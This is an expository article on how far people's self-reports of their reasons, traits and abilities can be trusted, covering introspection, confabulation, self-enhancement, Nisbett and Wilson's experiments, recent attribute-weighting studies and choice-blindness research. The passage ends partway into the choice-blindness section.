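# How far self-reports of character, abilities and behaviour can be trusted: rationalisation after the fact and favourable bias

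## What does a self-report claim, and how can it be checked?

A self-report is any statement that a subject makes about its own states, reasons, traits, abilities or conduct. Examples include "I have a headache", a job applicant's account of her strengths, and a questionnaire answer about last week's drinking. Psychologists have long both relied on such statements and distrusted them. As Sackur recounts in *Introspection* (2026), the founders of scientific psychology in the late nineteenth century took careful inner observation as their core method. Their successors gave it up in the 1920s, after disputes that no evidence could settle. In one dispute, over whether thought can occur without sensory imagery, each side had only its own introspections as evidence. Cognitive psychologists later brought self-reports back, but as something to explain. When a report conflicts with the best model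 built from behaviour and brain measurements, they trust the model.

Suppose Elena left a bank two years ago to work for a housing charity. When a friend asks her about the move, her answer contains six different kinds of claim.

| What Elena says | Kind of claim | What would make it true |
|---|---|---|
| She feels content with the job | Current state | How she feels as she speaks |
| She took it because the work matters | Cause of a choice | What moved her to accept two years ago |
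| She is a hard worker | Trait | How she works across many tasks and months |
| She is good at calming angry tenants | Ability | What happens when she deals with them |
| She stayed late most evenings last month | Past conduct | When she left the building |
| She will finish her accounting course by June | Future conduct | Whether she does |

### How Elena might have arrived at her answers

Introspection is a way of learning about one's own mind that draws on information an outside observer lacks. Philosophers usually define it more narrowly. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Introspection* (2010), an introspective process must at least produce judgements about current or very recent mental states, and only one's own. Philosophers disagree over whether it must also be direct, detect a state that already existed, or take some effort.

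The agreed conditions are enough to classify most of what Elena says. She can introspect her contentment but not why she changed jobs two years ago, though she may introspect that she now has a vivid memory of deciding. She cannot introspect her diligence either, since philosophers of mind generally doubt that anyone can introspect a character trait as they would a wish or a sensation. Sackur leaves open whether the introspection that laboratories measure, such as reporting where one's attention went during a visual search, lies on a continuum with knowledge of one's own traits. If it does not, people's skill at reporting their attention is little evidence of whether Elena is right to call herself diligent.

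Elena may have inferred it instead. A person can conclude that she likes Thai food from how often she drives across town to get it, and a neighbour who watched her drive could conclude the same. Inference about oneself gives good answers when the evidence is good. But it gives Elena no more authority than a well-placed colleague, except where she has more evidence, such as a memory of what she was thinking the night before she accepted. Some psychologists have argued that people know their own minds largely in the way they know other people's, though hardly anyone holds this without restriction. Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson, whose 1977 paper is the best-known challenge to the idea that people know their own reasons, still accepted that people know their attitudes and current sensations with "near certainty".

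A person who confabulates, by contrast, sincerely gives a false or ungrounded account of herself without knowing that it is ungrounded. Neurologists first observed this in patients with damaged memories. In *Stranger than Fiction*, Bortolotti (2017) describes Henry, who said he had been married for four months when it had been thirty years. When someone asked how he could then have four children, he falsely replied that he had adopted them. Henry was filling a gap in his memory with whatever seemed plausible, and he believed what he said.

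Definitions vary on whether a confabulation has to be false. Bortolotti prefers definitions based on a lack of grounds, because a person with no access to the evidence can still give a true explanation by accident. For example, if Elena has forgotten how she decided and gives the reason that someone like her would naturally have, she confabulates even if the worth of the work did attract her.

Post-hoc rationalisation means giving reasons, after an act or judgement, that make it look sensible but did not produce it. Jefferson (2018), in *Confabulation, Rationalisation and Morality*, distinguishes it from confabulation by the speaker's aim. Someone who confabulates wants to explain the act but cannot get at the real reason, while someone who rationalises wants to justify it and may know the real reason. In her example, a person walks past a beggar in icy rain, sees a friend stop to give money,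 and then reflects that the beggar would only have spent it on drugs. The walker could admit to having been cold and unwilling to dig out a wallet, and add that keeping the money also happened to be right. That would justify the act without making a false claim about its cause. Jefferson thinks people more often go on to treat the justification as the reason they acted, and then they are confabulating too. So if Elena knows that she left the bank to escape her manager, and mentions the worth of the charity's work only as a good thing about the move, she has said nothing untrue about her motives, but her account becomes false if she comes to believe that the work was why she moved.

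She could also be lying. *Lying and Deception* sets out the standard philosophical definition, on which a person lies by saying what she believes to be false with intent to deceive, although several philosophers now deny that the intent is necessary. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Definition of Lying and Deception* explains that the statement need not actually be false. A lie can therefore turn out to be true by accident, as a confabulation can, but a person who confabulates believes what she says.

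*Impression Management* (Leary and Kowalski, 1990) uses the term broadly, for everything people do to control the impressions others form of them. Research on self-reports needs a narrower sense that covers knowingly presenting oneself well to an audience, but not believing the flattering account oneself. People can do this without lying, as when Elena mentions her late evenings but not her long lunches.

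Impression management, or deliberately presenting oneself favourably, needs an audience, so researchers try to detect it by making answers anonymous. Delroy Paulhus's *Two-component models of socially desirable responding* (1984) compared questionnaire scores under anonymous and public conditions. The scales that its analysis had tied most closely to impression management rose most when the answers were public. Self-enhancement, which is holding or seeking a view of oneself more favourable than the evidence supports, should persist when answers are anonymous. Research on it assumes this, according to the Paulhus Lab's *Self-Enhancement*.

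Comparing public with private answers is a better tool than using "lie scales" alone. These scales mark people down for claiming rare virtues such as never swearing, even though some people never swear. Uziel (2014) raised this objection in the title of a paper, *Impression management ("Lie") scales are associated with interpersonally oriented self-control, not other-deception*.

### Four checks

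The simplest check is to compare the report with an external criterion, such as a record, a test score or an expert's appraisal. The charity's door log will show whether Elena stayed late, and the college will know about the course by the end of June. Of the checks that researchers use, only this one can show that a particular person is wrong, and by how much. It cannot show why, because a liar and a confabulator can be wrong by the same amount.

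Zell, Strickhouser and colleagues (2019), in *The Better-Than-Average Effect in Comparative Self-Evaluation*, point out that many of the traits on which people rate themselves, including honesty and extraversion, have no established objective measure. Even when a measure exists, its units may differ from those of the self-rating. If Elena rates her diligence at 6 out of 7 and the log shows 46 hours a week, the two numbers can't be subtracted to find her error. A researcher can test whether people with higher self-ratings log more hours, but not whether the ratings are too high.

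No log records why Elena took the job. To check explanations of this kind, researchers use a planted cause, an influence they introduce themselves so that they know whether the subject's explanation leaves it out. In Nisbett and Wilson's standard example, shoppers chose among identical pairs of stockings and favoured the pair on the right. A recruitment site could run a similar test by showing the charity's advertisement at the top of the page to 100 people and near the bottom to another 100. Suppose 50 apply in the first group and 30 in the second. Chance aside, the advertisement's position brought in at least 20 people, but nobody can tell which ones. An applicant who praises the charity's work and never mentions the advertisement's position may be one of those who would have applied anyway. Even if an explanation does omit an influence, the stated reason may still have mattered, since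 worthwhile work and a prominent advertisement can act together.

Bortolotti illustrates another ambiguity with three imaginary shoppers. Each takes the rightmost of four identical pairs of stockings and says it was the brightest.

- Sylvia really did believe that it was the brightest and chose it for that reason. She is wrong about the stockings and right about herself.
- Roberto responded to the position and came up with the brightness afterwards, so he confabulates.
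- Swati heard the question as a request for a justification and never meant to report a cause.

Bortolotti considers Roberto's case the most plausible reading of the real experiment, but grants that some shoppers may have resembled Sylvia or Swati. An experimenter can prevent Swati's misunderstanding by asking directly whether position played a part. The experimenters suggested this to the real shoppers, who denied it. The question is less helpful in Sylvia's case, because position may have made the stockings look brighter to her. She could then honestly deny choosing by position without noticing that it had influenced her belief about their brightness.

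In an observer control, researchers put the same question to the subject and to an outsider who sees the same situation or behaviour, to test whether the subject knows anything more. Nisbett and his colleagues had people judge a job applicant. Those who learned that the applicant had spilled coffee during the interview did not realise how much this affected their rating of the applicant's flexibility. The influences that participants named in such experiments closely matched those that outside observers guessed, so Nisbett and his colleagues inferred that both groups were applying the same everyday theories about what sways people.

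The match between subjects' and observers' answers supports that inference but doesn't prove it, because a subject may remember what an observer correctly guesses. The comparison is most informative where everyday theory is mistaken, because subjects who make the same mistake as observers evidently didn't use any better information. Where subjects are more accurate than observers, researchers still have to find out whether the subjects introspected or just knew more about their own past.

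For traits with no criterion, researchers compare self-ratings with the group's own average. If most of the charity's staff say they work harder than the average colleague, their ratings look suspect even though nobody has measured anyone's work. Psychologists use this method to study the better-than-average effect, the tendency to rate one's own traits and abilities above those of the average peer. Zell and colleagues describe four versions. Participants may rate themselves against the average person on a single scale, rate themselves and the average person on separate scales, say whether they are above or below average, or estimate what percentage of people they surpass.

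Most of these versions share a weakness, which is that most people can be above a mean. If nine of ten employees work 40 hours a week and the tenth works 10, the average is 37, and nine of the ten can truthfully claim to exceed it. No more than half can exceed the median, which is why Zell and colleagues regard the percentile version as the least ambiguous. All four versions yield a result about the group, so Elena may well be the hardest worker in the building even if the group as a whole overrates itself.

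### Bias and accuracy

Self-ratings can be accurate in two senses, and findings that appear to conflict often concern different senses. Mean-level bias is the average gap between self-ratings and the truth. Rank-order accuracy is the correlation between self-ratings and the truth, a number from -1 to 1 that shows whether people who rate themselves higher really are higher. Suppose the charity has three offices of five people each, and each office has the same spread of true scores on a skill test.

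| | Person 1 | Person 2 | Person 3 | Person 4 | Person 5 | Bias | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True score | 40 | 50 | 60 | 70 | 80 | | |
| Self-rating, Leeds | 60 | 70 | 80 | 90 | 100 | +20 | 1 |
| Self-rating, York | 80 | 40 | 60 | 70 | 50 | 0 | -0.3 |
| Self-rating, Hull | 70 | 72 | 74 | 76 | 78 | +14 | 1 |

Whether self-ratings are accurate on average is a separate question from whether they rank people correctly. Suppose everyone in Leeds overrates their skill by 20 points. A manager there could still find the most skilled person by picking whoever gave the highest self-rating. That method would fail in York if self-ratings there were exactly right on average but the least skilled person gave the highest one.

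The truth and bias model, which West and Kenny published in 2011 for judgements about people in general, states the point as a rule. A truth force pulls a judgement towards reality, and bias forces pull it towards one end of the scale or the other. Zell and colleagues apply the model to self-ratings, and stress that bias and accuracy can rise together, move in opposite directions or have nothing to do with each other. A simple linear version gathers the bias forces into one constant:

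S = M + d + t(T − M) + e

S is a person's self-rating, T is their true score and M is the group's average true score. The constant d is the mean-level bias, t is how strongly self-ratings follow true scores, and e is the remainder. In Leeds, d is 20, t is 1 and e is 0. In York, d is 0, t is -0.3 and e accounts for 91 per cent of the variation in self-ratings.

The Hull staff's ratings show why a correlation alone can mislead. The staff rank themselves in the right order, so the correlation is perfect, but t is only 0.2 because their ratings vary much less than their skills. The weakest overrates herself by 30 points and the strongest underrates himself by 2, so the average gap of 14 doesn't describe either of them.

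### The two theses

Research on whether self-reports can be trusted has concentrated on two claims. The first is that people often explain their choices and judgements afterwards with made-up accounts, citing reasons that played little or no part in them. The second is that people tend to view their own traits, abilities and conduct too favourably. Neither claim implies the other. Elena could invent an unflattering motive for leaving the bank, and she could overrate her diligence without explaining any of her choices.

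The thesis about favourable beliefs predicts a positive d that persists when nobody is watching. High correlations between self-ratings and the truth do not refute it, as the Leeds office shows. The thesis about explanations predicts that people will leave out planted causes that influenced them, and will be no better than observers at naming what did. The hardest part of this thesis to test is the word "often". Nisbett and Wilson expected people to be especially blind to influences such as position and serial order, which seem absurd as reasons for liking anything. An experiment built around such an influence shows that people can go wrong, but not how often they do. Von Eckhardt (2017), in *Introspection, psychology of*, discusses Nisbett and Wilson's work alongside that of Ericsson and Simon, who modelled how people produce verbal reports and used the model to identify the conditions under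 which those reports are reliable.

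## Do people know what caused their choices?

Nisbett and Wilson (1977), in *Telling More Than We Can Know*, argued that people often don't know what caused their choices, and that even those who name the right cause haven't observed it at work in their own minds. They thought that a person explaining her behaviour judges which features of the situation would plausibly lead someone to behave that way, and names the most plausible one. Several psychologists had already suggested that people are conscious only of the results of their thinking. Nisbett and Wilson set out to fill a gap in this earlier work, which they said relied on research into perception and memory and cited no data on how people choose, judge or solve problems.

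### Influences that people missed

In the stocking experiment, Nisbett and Wilson posed as market researchers in shops and asked passers-by which of several garments was the best quality. They had meant to vary the garments' smell, but that didn't work, and they found by accident that people preferred the rightmost item. This preference appeared among 378 people who judged four different nightgowns and 52 who judged four identical pairs of stockings. The stocking group chose the rightmost pair almost four times as often as the leftmost. Nobody gave position as a reason, and nearly everyone denied its effect when the interviewers raised it, usually with "a worried glance at the interviewer".

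In an older experiment, which Norman Maier published in 1931, participants had to tie together two cords that hung from the ceiling, too far apart for anyone to hold one and reach the other. They quickly found easy solutions, such as lengthening one cord with an extension lead, but Maier kept asking for another. Once they were stuck, he casually set one of the cords swinging as he walked past. Typically within 45 seconds, the participant tied a weight to a cord, swung it like a pendulum and caught it while holding the other. Maier then asked how the idea had come to them. Some said it had just dawned on them, and a psychology professor described imagining monkeys swinging from trees. Even under persistent questioning, slightly fewer than a third mentioned the moving cord.

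Some of Maier's participants had first seen him twirl a weight on a cord, a hint he had found to be useless. They all said that the twirling had helped and that the swinging cord had not. Nisbett and Wilson therefore doubt that even the participants who correctly named the swinging cord had observed its effect. Those participants may have picked the most plausible cause in the room. But the result comes from a single type of spatial puzzle, and people may find spatial thinking unusually hard to describe.

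In another experiment, 81 students memorised word pairs, some of which the experimenters had picked to influence their answers to later questions. Students who had learned "ocean-moon", for instance, were more likely to answer "Tide" when asked to name a detergent. Across eight such cues, the frequency of the target answers doubled from 10 to 20 per cent. The students could recall nearly all the pairs but almost never gave them as a reason for their answers. They said instead that Tide was the best-known detergent, or that their mothers used it.

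Many of those answers may have been right, since about half of the cued students who gave a target answer would have given it anyway. When the experimenters asked about the word pairs directly, about a third of the students said the pairs had probably affected them, which is below half but not drastically. The students were much worse at identifying which target words the cues had affected. For each target word, the experimenters divided the number of students who reported an influence by an estimate of how many the cue had influenced. The result ranged from 0 per cent, where nobody reported an influence, to 244 per cent, where more than twice as many students reported one as were estimated to have been influenced.

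People also credited influences that had no detectable effect. In one of Nisbett and Wilson's studies, 152 students read a passage from John Updike's novel *Rabbit, Run* in which a drunken mother accidentally lets her baby drown. Some versions left out a description of the baby's messy crib. This made no detectable difference to how moving readers found the passage, yet 86 per cent of those who had read the description said it had added to the impact. In another study, some students watched a documentary while a power saw ran outside, and others watched it out of focus. Neither distraction changed their ratings of the film. Most of those who saw the blurred film correctly said the blur had not affected their ratings, but 55 per cent of those who heard the saw said it had lowered at least one of theirs.

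Nisbett and Wilson admit that they chose situations in which they expected participants to be mistaken, but add that they were bad at choosing them. Most of the influences they expected to matter had no effect, and many they expected not to matter did. They were generally no better at predicting the effects than their participants were at reporting them, which fits the idea that both groups relied on common sense. Nisbett and Wilson also grant that some shoppers may have denied the effect of position to avoid looking foolish.

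### What outsiders guessed

Nisbett and Wilson use the term "causal theories" for common-sense beliefs about why people act or feel as they do. Some are explicit rules, such as that drivers stop because the light has changed. People absorb others from their culture, draw them from experience or improvise them on the spot. Suppose a man says that he enjoyed a party because he liked the people there. Nisbett and Wilson suspect that he has asked himself why people in general enjoy parties, and then quickly checked that the people he most dislikes weren't there, which is the only step that uses information a stranger lacks.

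If people explain their choices by applying shared theories, outsiders who hold the same theories should give the same answers, including wrong ones where the theories are wrong. Nisbett and Nancy Bellows tested this in an experiment using a long file on a woman applying to be a counsellor at a crisis centre. They varied five facts: whether the file said she was attractive, had an excellent academic record, had spilled coffee over the interviewer's desk or had been in a serious car accident, and whether the reader expected to meet her. Female participants read the file and rated how much they liked the applicant and how sympathetic, intelligent and flexible she seemed. They then said how much each fact had affected each rating.

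Different readers saw different combinations of facts, so the experimenters could calculate each fact's actual average effect. Observers, who never read the file, answered general questions, such as how knowing that someone was physically attractive would affect their liking for that person. The table shows the correlations.

| Rating | Readers' reports and observers' guesses | Readers' reports and actual effects |
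|---|---|---|
| Intelligence | 0.99 | 0.94 |
| Liking | 0.89 | -0.31 |
| Sympathy | 0.84 | 0.14 |
| Flexibility | 0.77 | 0.11 |

Most people know that good grades suggest intelligence, and the readers were right about what had affected their ratings of intelligence. But the observers' guesses were just as accurate, with a correlation of 0.98. On the other three ratings, the readers' reports bore almost no relation to the actual effects but still resembled the observers' guesses.

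Each of these correlations compares only five pairs of averages, one pair for each fact. With so few points, a correlation near zero could mean that readers knew nothing about what affected their liking or that they knew a fair amount. The resemblance between readers and observers is harder to dismiss, because it appeared on all four ratings. Nisbett and Wilson concluded that later research should count a correct report as evidence of awareness only if it is more accurate than the guess of an observer who has a general description of the situation.

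### The argument and its critics

The case against introspection of causes has four steps.

1. People often fail to name influences that affected them, and often name others that did nothing.
2. Outsiders who have only a description of the situation name the same influences, rightly or wrongly.
3. If people do no better than outsiders at explaining their own choices, they are using no information that outsiders lack.
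4. So people explain their choices by applying shared theories about causes, even when the explanations are correct.

Participants may have missed the influences because the experiments gave them no chance to notice. Each shopper saw the stockings in one arrangement, and even the experimenters discovered the effect of position only by comparing many shoppers. *In Search of Introspection* (MacCoun, 1983) recounts that several critics made this point. Nisbett and Lee Ross replied that daily life gives people no better chance, since a student meets a warm teacher or a cold one, never two who differ only in warmth. The objection explains why shoppers couldn't tell whether position mattered, but they should then have said that they didn't know, and nearly all of them said it didn't matter.

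*Telling Just What We Know* (2025), a philosophical rereading of the stocking experiment, rejects the usual view that it discredits introspection. The article argues that sceptics have confused the process of deciding with its psychological causes, and that people introspect only the process. It also argues that sceptics have mistaken reasoning and retrospection for introspection. The first distinction might apply to Nisbett and Wilson's own guess that people were shopping around, holding off on the stockings they saw first in favour of later ones. A shopper could be aware of examining each pair in turn and settling on the last, but she could not observe that she would have chosen a different pair if someone had rearranged the table. Position would then be a cause of her choice but not one of her reasons, because people don't think stockings are better for being on the right.

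This defence protects introspection by narrowing what it covers. A friend who asks Elena why she left the bank wants to know what caused her to leave. Elena could describe her deliberations perfectly without mentioning that cause. The shoppers also denied that position had any effect, which goes beyond describing how they had decided.

Other critics objected to the comparison with outsiders. Nisbett and Bellows had averaged the readers' reports before comparing them with the actual effects. Smith and Miller argued in a 1978 reply that this was the wrong way to test whether individuals know what influenced them, and they reanalysed the data person by person. According to MacCoun, readers who said that a fact had influenced them tended to give above-average ratings on that item. The correlations were small but statistically significant. As with the self-ratings in Leeds, people's reports can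 be wrong on average and still show correctly how people differ from one another. If most readers said that the coffee spill had lowered their liking for the applicant when it had raised it, those who reported the smallest drop might still be those whose liking had risen most.

But a reader who noticed that she had rated the applicant very highly could also have inferred that the attractive description had swayed her. An outsider who saw the rating could have made the same inference, but Nisbett and Bellows's observers did not see the ratings.

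Later researchers had each person make many judgements so that they could calculate what influenced that person. In Peter White's 1980 experiment, participants rated how much they liked 32 fictitious people. Some explained each rating immediately and others a week later. According to MacCoun, the first group was more accurate on three of the traits, which suggested that they remembered something about how they had judged. *A constructive replication of White's alleged refutation of Nisbett and Wilson* (1987) reanalysed White's data and found no evidence that memory had helped. A new experiment with 51 undergraduates didn't support his hypothesis either. A sample of that size could miss a modest benefit, but the reanalysis alone removes the original reason for believing in one.

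Two other studies that MacCoun reviews had conflicting results. Wright and Rip had 140 high-school students and their parents rank 32 imaginary colleges, then estimate how much each feature of a college had mattered to themselves and to the rest of the family. People judged what had influenced their own rankings more accurately than their relatives did, even though the relatives knew them well and had done the same task. Weiss and Brown had women record their mood every day for two months, along with possible influences such as the weather and the day of the week. The women's beliefs about what had affected their mood differed greatly from what the records showed, and were almost identical to outsiders' guesses. One likely reason the results differed is that the students and parents could compare the colleges' features on the page, while the women had to notice patterns over two months.

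John Adair and Barry Spinner, in *Subjects' access to cognitive processes* (1981), argue that the comparison with outsiders is confounded. They also think that an analysis of demand characteristics, the cues from which participants can infer what an experimenter expects, undermines Nisbett and Wilson's data. If participants and outsiders both respond to such cues, they will agree regardless of what the participants know about themselves.

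Smith and Miller also complained that no evidence could refute Nisbett and Wilson's theory as stated, because wrong explanations supported it and right ones counted as lucky guesses. The comparison with outsiders partly answers this, since evidence that people regularly outdid well-informed outsiders would count against the theory. But Nisbett and Wilson could explain such evidence away. They allowed that people sometimes do better because they know their own sensations, intentions and past reactions, and they classed this as knowledge of mental content rather than mental processes. As Smith and Miller objected, they never defined the processes that people supposedly can't report.

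### Thinking aloud and looking back

In Anders Ericsson and Herbert Simon's model, which MacCoun summarises, people hold recently processed information in short-term memory and can voice it as they work. Afterwards they can report only what they can retrieve from long-term memory. Ericsson and Simon therefore recommended that researchers ask people to say what they are thinking during a task, without asking them to explain it. If a thought is already in words, saying it aloud should not change the thinking.

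Thinking aloud would probably not have revealed the position effect. A shopper can say aloud only what enters her short-term memory, and Ericsson and Simon never claimed that people could report processes that leave little trace there. Their model and Nisbett and Wilson's theory agree about the stockings but differ over deliberate thinking, such as working through an anagram.

Russo, Johnson and Stephens (1989), in *The validity of verbal protocols*, tested the recommendation on 24 students. The students added three-digit numbers mentally, solved anagrams, picked the gamble with the higher expected payoff, and completed patterns of figures. Compared with working in silence, thinking aloud lowered accuracy by 14 percentage points on addition and raised it by 20 on the gambles. It made no significant difference on the other two tasks. The result for the gambles was a problem for Ericsson and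 Simon, because the task met their conditions and talking should not have changed accuracy.

Reports given afterwards were even less reliable. When the students could see only their own answers, they made between 25 and 74 per cent fewer statements about their thinking than when they thought aloud, depending on the task. When they could see the addition problem again, they reported an average of 5.2 early steps, compared with 3.6 when thinking aloud. Russo and colleagues suspect that people reconstruct such steps from the problem itself. But the researchers had no perfect record of anyone's thoughts, so some of the extra steps may have been real ones that students didn't mention while thinking aloud.

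MacCoun tested whether people would name influences on their judgements more accurately if they formed those judgements attentively. Participants evaluated 32 people from lists of traits. A third thought aloud, a third were told to attend carefully, and a third received no special instructions. They reported what had influenced them either immediately or a week later. Their reports were significantly accurate, but accuracy did not differ significantly between conditions. Participants evidently knew something about their own judgements, but thinking aloud and paying extra attention did not explain how they knew it.

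### A hundred choices between homes

In Nisbett and Wilson's own review, the best evidence for self-knowledge came from studies of professionals, in which clinical psychologists diagnosed many patients or stockbrokers assessed many stocks. Investigators calculated how much weight each person gave to each piece of information and compared it with the weight the person claimed to give it. Almost all the studies found some correspondence. Nisbett and Wilson replied that these people had merely learned the rules of their trade. As controls, they asked for studies of what weights the professionals would state before seeing any cases, or would attribute to a colleague.

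Johansson, Hall and colleagues noted in *How something can be said about Telling More Than We Can Know* (2006), a paper on choice blindness, that nearly everyone cited Nisbett and Wilson's 1977 paper but no empirical research programme was continuing its work. In 2025, Morris, Carlson and colleagues returned to the question of whether people know how much weight they give each attribute when choosing, in *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes*. They studied 1,144 participants from American samples that were representative in age, race and gender.

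Each participant in the main studies made 100 choices between two options. The options were imaginary homes to rent in two studies and real films in a third, where participants had to watch the trailer of one film they had chosen. A table on the screen listed nine attributes of each option, such as a home's size, the quality of its kitchen and the traffic nearby. The researchers told participants at the start to pay attention to how they were choosing, but didn't tell them they would have to describe it. Afterwards, participants rated how much they had cared about each attribute and said whether they had used each of three shortcuts.

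Without shortcuts, a person values an option by adding up its attributes:

V = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + w₉x₉

Each x is the option's score on an attribute, from 0 to 1, and each w is the weight the person gives that attribute. The person can simplify the weights by using only one attribute, or by giving equal weight to every attribute that matters to them. They can simplify the scores by noting only which option is better on each attribute, not by how much. Counting the full weights and scores, there are three ways of weighting and two ways of scoring, which makes six methods of choosing.

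The method can change the choice. Suppose Home A has 2,000 square feet and Home B has 1,600, in a market where homes range from 1,000 to 3,000. They score 0.5 and 0.3 for size. Home A's kitchen scores 0.1 and Home B's scores 0.9. Someone who gives size a weight of 0.75 and the kitchen 0.2 might choose in any of these ways:

| Method | Value of A | Value of B | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full weights and scores | 0.395 | 0.405 | B |
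| Size only | 0.5 | 0.3 | A |
| Size and kitchen weighted equally | 0.6 | 1.2 | B |
| Full weights, but noting only which home is better | 0.75 | 0.2 | A |

The researchers used differences like these over 100 choices to estimate which method and weights best fitted each person's behaviour. Only 40 per cent of participants used the full method. Earlier studies had assumed that everyone did, so they may have underestimated people's self-awareness by comparing their reports with the wrong model.

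Morris and colleagues then correlated each person's nine reported weights with the nine that fitted their choices.

| | Homes, first study | Homes, second study | Films |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average correlation | 0.80 | 0.86 | 0.57 |
| Average without people who used one attribute | 0.75 | 0.82 | 0.52 |
| Average for paid observers | about 0.63 | no observers | about 0.32 |
| Participants who named the correct method | 35% | 36% | 47% |

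About half of the participants in the home studies used a single attribute and could get a correlation of nearly 1 just by naming it, but leaving them out hardly lowers the average correlations. A high correlation can also hide errors in size, as it did in the Hull office, but here those errors were small. Reported and fitted weights differed by an average of 0.12 to 0.21 on a scale from -1 to 1.

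People knew less about how they had combined the attributes. Participants identified the whole method correctly two to three times as often as the one in six expected from guessing, but more than half were still wrong about at least one shortcut.

The observers in the table provide a demanding version of the test that Nisbett and Wilson had asked for. Each observer saw all the choices that one participant had made and tried to report that participant's weights and method. Morris and colleagues paid the observers, but not the original participants, a bonus for accuracy. Observers still did worse than participants on the weights, and participants were 24 to 35 per cent more likely to name the correct method. Because these observers had seen every choice, whereas Nisbett and Bellows's had only one-line descriptions, the participants must have known something that their behaviour did not reveal.

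Specialists underestimated how accurately people could report their weights. The researchers described the home studies to 147 decision scientists, who predicted an average correlation of 0.44. Only three predicted 0.80, and none predicted more. The specialists were almost exactly right about how many people would name the correct method of combining the weights, guessing 36 per cent on average.

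Participants' accuracy in explaining their choices ranged from near perfect to worse than chance. Questionnaires on how much they reflected on themselves and how much insight they thought they had didn't predict their accuracy. People who feel they understand their own choices may be no better than others at explaining them.

Participants' advantage over observers may have come from prior knowledge of their own tastes rather than from introspection. Someone who already knew that she hated traffic noise could report giving traffic a large weight without having noticed how she chose. Morris and colleagues think prior knowledge is unlikely to explain the whole advantage. People with more experience of renting homes or choosing films were no more accurate, and observers did no better when they were demographically similar to the participant. That evidence is indirect, since a person can know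 her tastes without having rented many homes. Asking people for their weights before they choose, as Nisbett and Wilson suggested, would be a better test, but participants in these studies reported them only afterwards. If prior knowledge is the source of the advantage, people's reports are just as accurate, but they are weaker evidence that people can observe how they make a choice.

### Why both findings can be right

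Accurate reporting was easier in the home-rental experiments than in the stocking experiment. Participants were told to pay attention to how they chose. The screen showed every attribute that the researchers would later ask about, so participants didn't have to work out what might have influenced them. They also saw those attributes vary over 100 choices, while each shopper chose only once. And the researchers planted no hidden influence, since people commonly regard attributes like size and traffic as reasons for renting or rejecting a home.

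Nisbett and Wilson had predicted that reports would be accurate under roughly these conditions, when the real influences are noticeable and plausible and have few plausible rivals, but that they would generally be no more accurate than outsiders' predictions. Morris and colleagues found that reports were accurate, which fits the first prediction. They also found that people were more accurate than observers, which counts against Nisbett and Wilson's claim that even correct reports come only from shared theories.

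The newer experiments could not have caught a mistake like the shoppers'. Morris and colleagues randomised the order of the two homes and of the attributes so that order would not distort the results. If a participant tended to prefer whichever home came second, that would have added noise to her fitted weights, but nobody asked her about it. She could have known exactly how much she cared about kitchens without realising that order affected her choices.

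How far to trust people's explanations depends on what they claim. If Elena compared her two jobs point by point and still remembers the comparison, her report that she cared more about worthwhile work than about salary deserves a good deal of trust. There is much less reason to trust her if she denies that the advertisement's place on the page had any effect. Most real choices fall between these two cases, because people seldom choose from a table of attributes. Morris and colleagues acknowledge that people may find it harder to notice an attribute's influence when nobody has set it out so plainly.

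They also propose an experiment combining the two designs. Subtle visual cues can alter how people choose between options with several attributes. The experimenters would introduce such a cue partway through a long series of choices and ask participants how their way of choosing had changed. Participants would not be able to infer the answer from common sense or from lifelong knowledge of their own tastes, so accurate reports would be hard to explain without introspection.

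## Do people defend choices and judgements with reasons that played no part in them?

Nisbett and Wilson could show that position swayed shoppers as a group, but not that any particular shopper's explanation was false. Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and their colleagues at Lund University in Sweden tested individual explanations by secretly handing people the option they had just rejected and asking why they had chosen it. A reason that fits only the rejected option can't have been the reason for the choice. In what the researchers called choice blindness, people fail to report the swap and often defend the option they were given.

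### The switched photographs

Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2005), in *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome*, showed 120 people 15 pairs of photographs of women's faces. For each pair, the experimenter held up two cards and the participant pointed to the more attractive face. The experimenter then laid the cards face down and slid one across the table for the participant to pick up. In six rounds, he asked the participant to explain the choice. In three of those six, he had hidden behind each visible card a second card showing the other face. He slid the hidden card across while covering the original with his sleeve, so the participant picked up the face they had turned down.

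Participants noticed 46 of the 354 switches at once, or 13 per cent. The total rose to no more than 26 per cent when it included switches they claimed in a later interview to have noticed. Each participant had either two seconds, five seconds or unlimited time to look at each pair. Unlimited time helped a little, but even when the faces also looked quite different, people noticed no more than 27 per cent of the switches at once.

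Some explanations were clearly confabulated. A participant who had chosen a blonde might say he had picked her for her dark hair, which only the woman on the card in his hand had. Others must have come from the original choice, as when a participant holding a picture of a solemn woman said she had chosen the face for its smile. Many were too general to assign to either face. Raters who didn't know which rounds involved a switch scored the explanations for emotion, detail and certainty, and found no difference between switched and ordinary rounds.

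Raters can miss things, so Johansson and colleagues (2006) collected new explanations from 80 people and analysed the words they used. After excluding the switches that people had noticed, they had 228 explanations of real choices and 163 of switched ones. Some participants answered briefly, averaging 20 words. The experimenter encouraged others to keep talking for up to a minute, and they averaged 97.

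The researchers expected huge differences between explanations of real choices and switched ones. People inventing a reason might hedge more, pause more, give fewer details, use simpler language or show the verbal habits of liars. On more than 30 measures, only two differences reached the usual threshold for significance, and only in the long explanations. Nouns made up 8.9 per cent of the words about real choices and 7.8 per cent of those about switched ones, while positive adjectives made up 4.7 and 3.7 per cent respectively. With so many comparisons, chance could easily produce two such results, and neither appeared when the researchers checked the explanations from 2005. The methods could detect differences, since they revealed more than 20 between men's and women's explanations.

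This similarity casts doubt on ordinary explanations too. People explaining a real choice could draw on their memory of making it, but those defending a switched face have no memory of preferring it. If such memories contributed much, explanations of real choices should have been more detailed or more confident. Perhaps people who receive the right card also just look at the face and describe what is nice about it. The 2005 paper raised this possibility as a "radical reading" of its results, on which confabulation is normal and truthful reporting is "something that needs to be argued for".

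But explanations can sound alike and still have different origins. A witness who remembers a red car and another who sincerely misremembers a blue car as red will give the same testimony. The word analysis shows that Elena's friend can't judge whether her account of leaving the bank is true by how fluent, detailed or confident it is. The account could still be true, and the studies of choices between homes suggest that people can sometimes report their reasons better than a well-informed observer could. Johansson and colleagues claimed only that introspection about some kinds of decision may sometimes be confabulated, and left the broader idea for further experiments.

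### Did they fail to notice, or just fail to say so?

In a commentary on the 2006 paper, the neuroscientists James Moore and Patrick Haggard suggested that some participants may have suspected a switch but been unwilling to tell the experimenter. They also pointed out that the choices didn't matter much. When little is at stake, making up a reason may be easier than accepting that one's action has failed.

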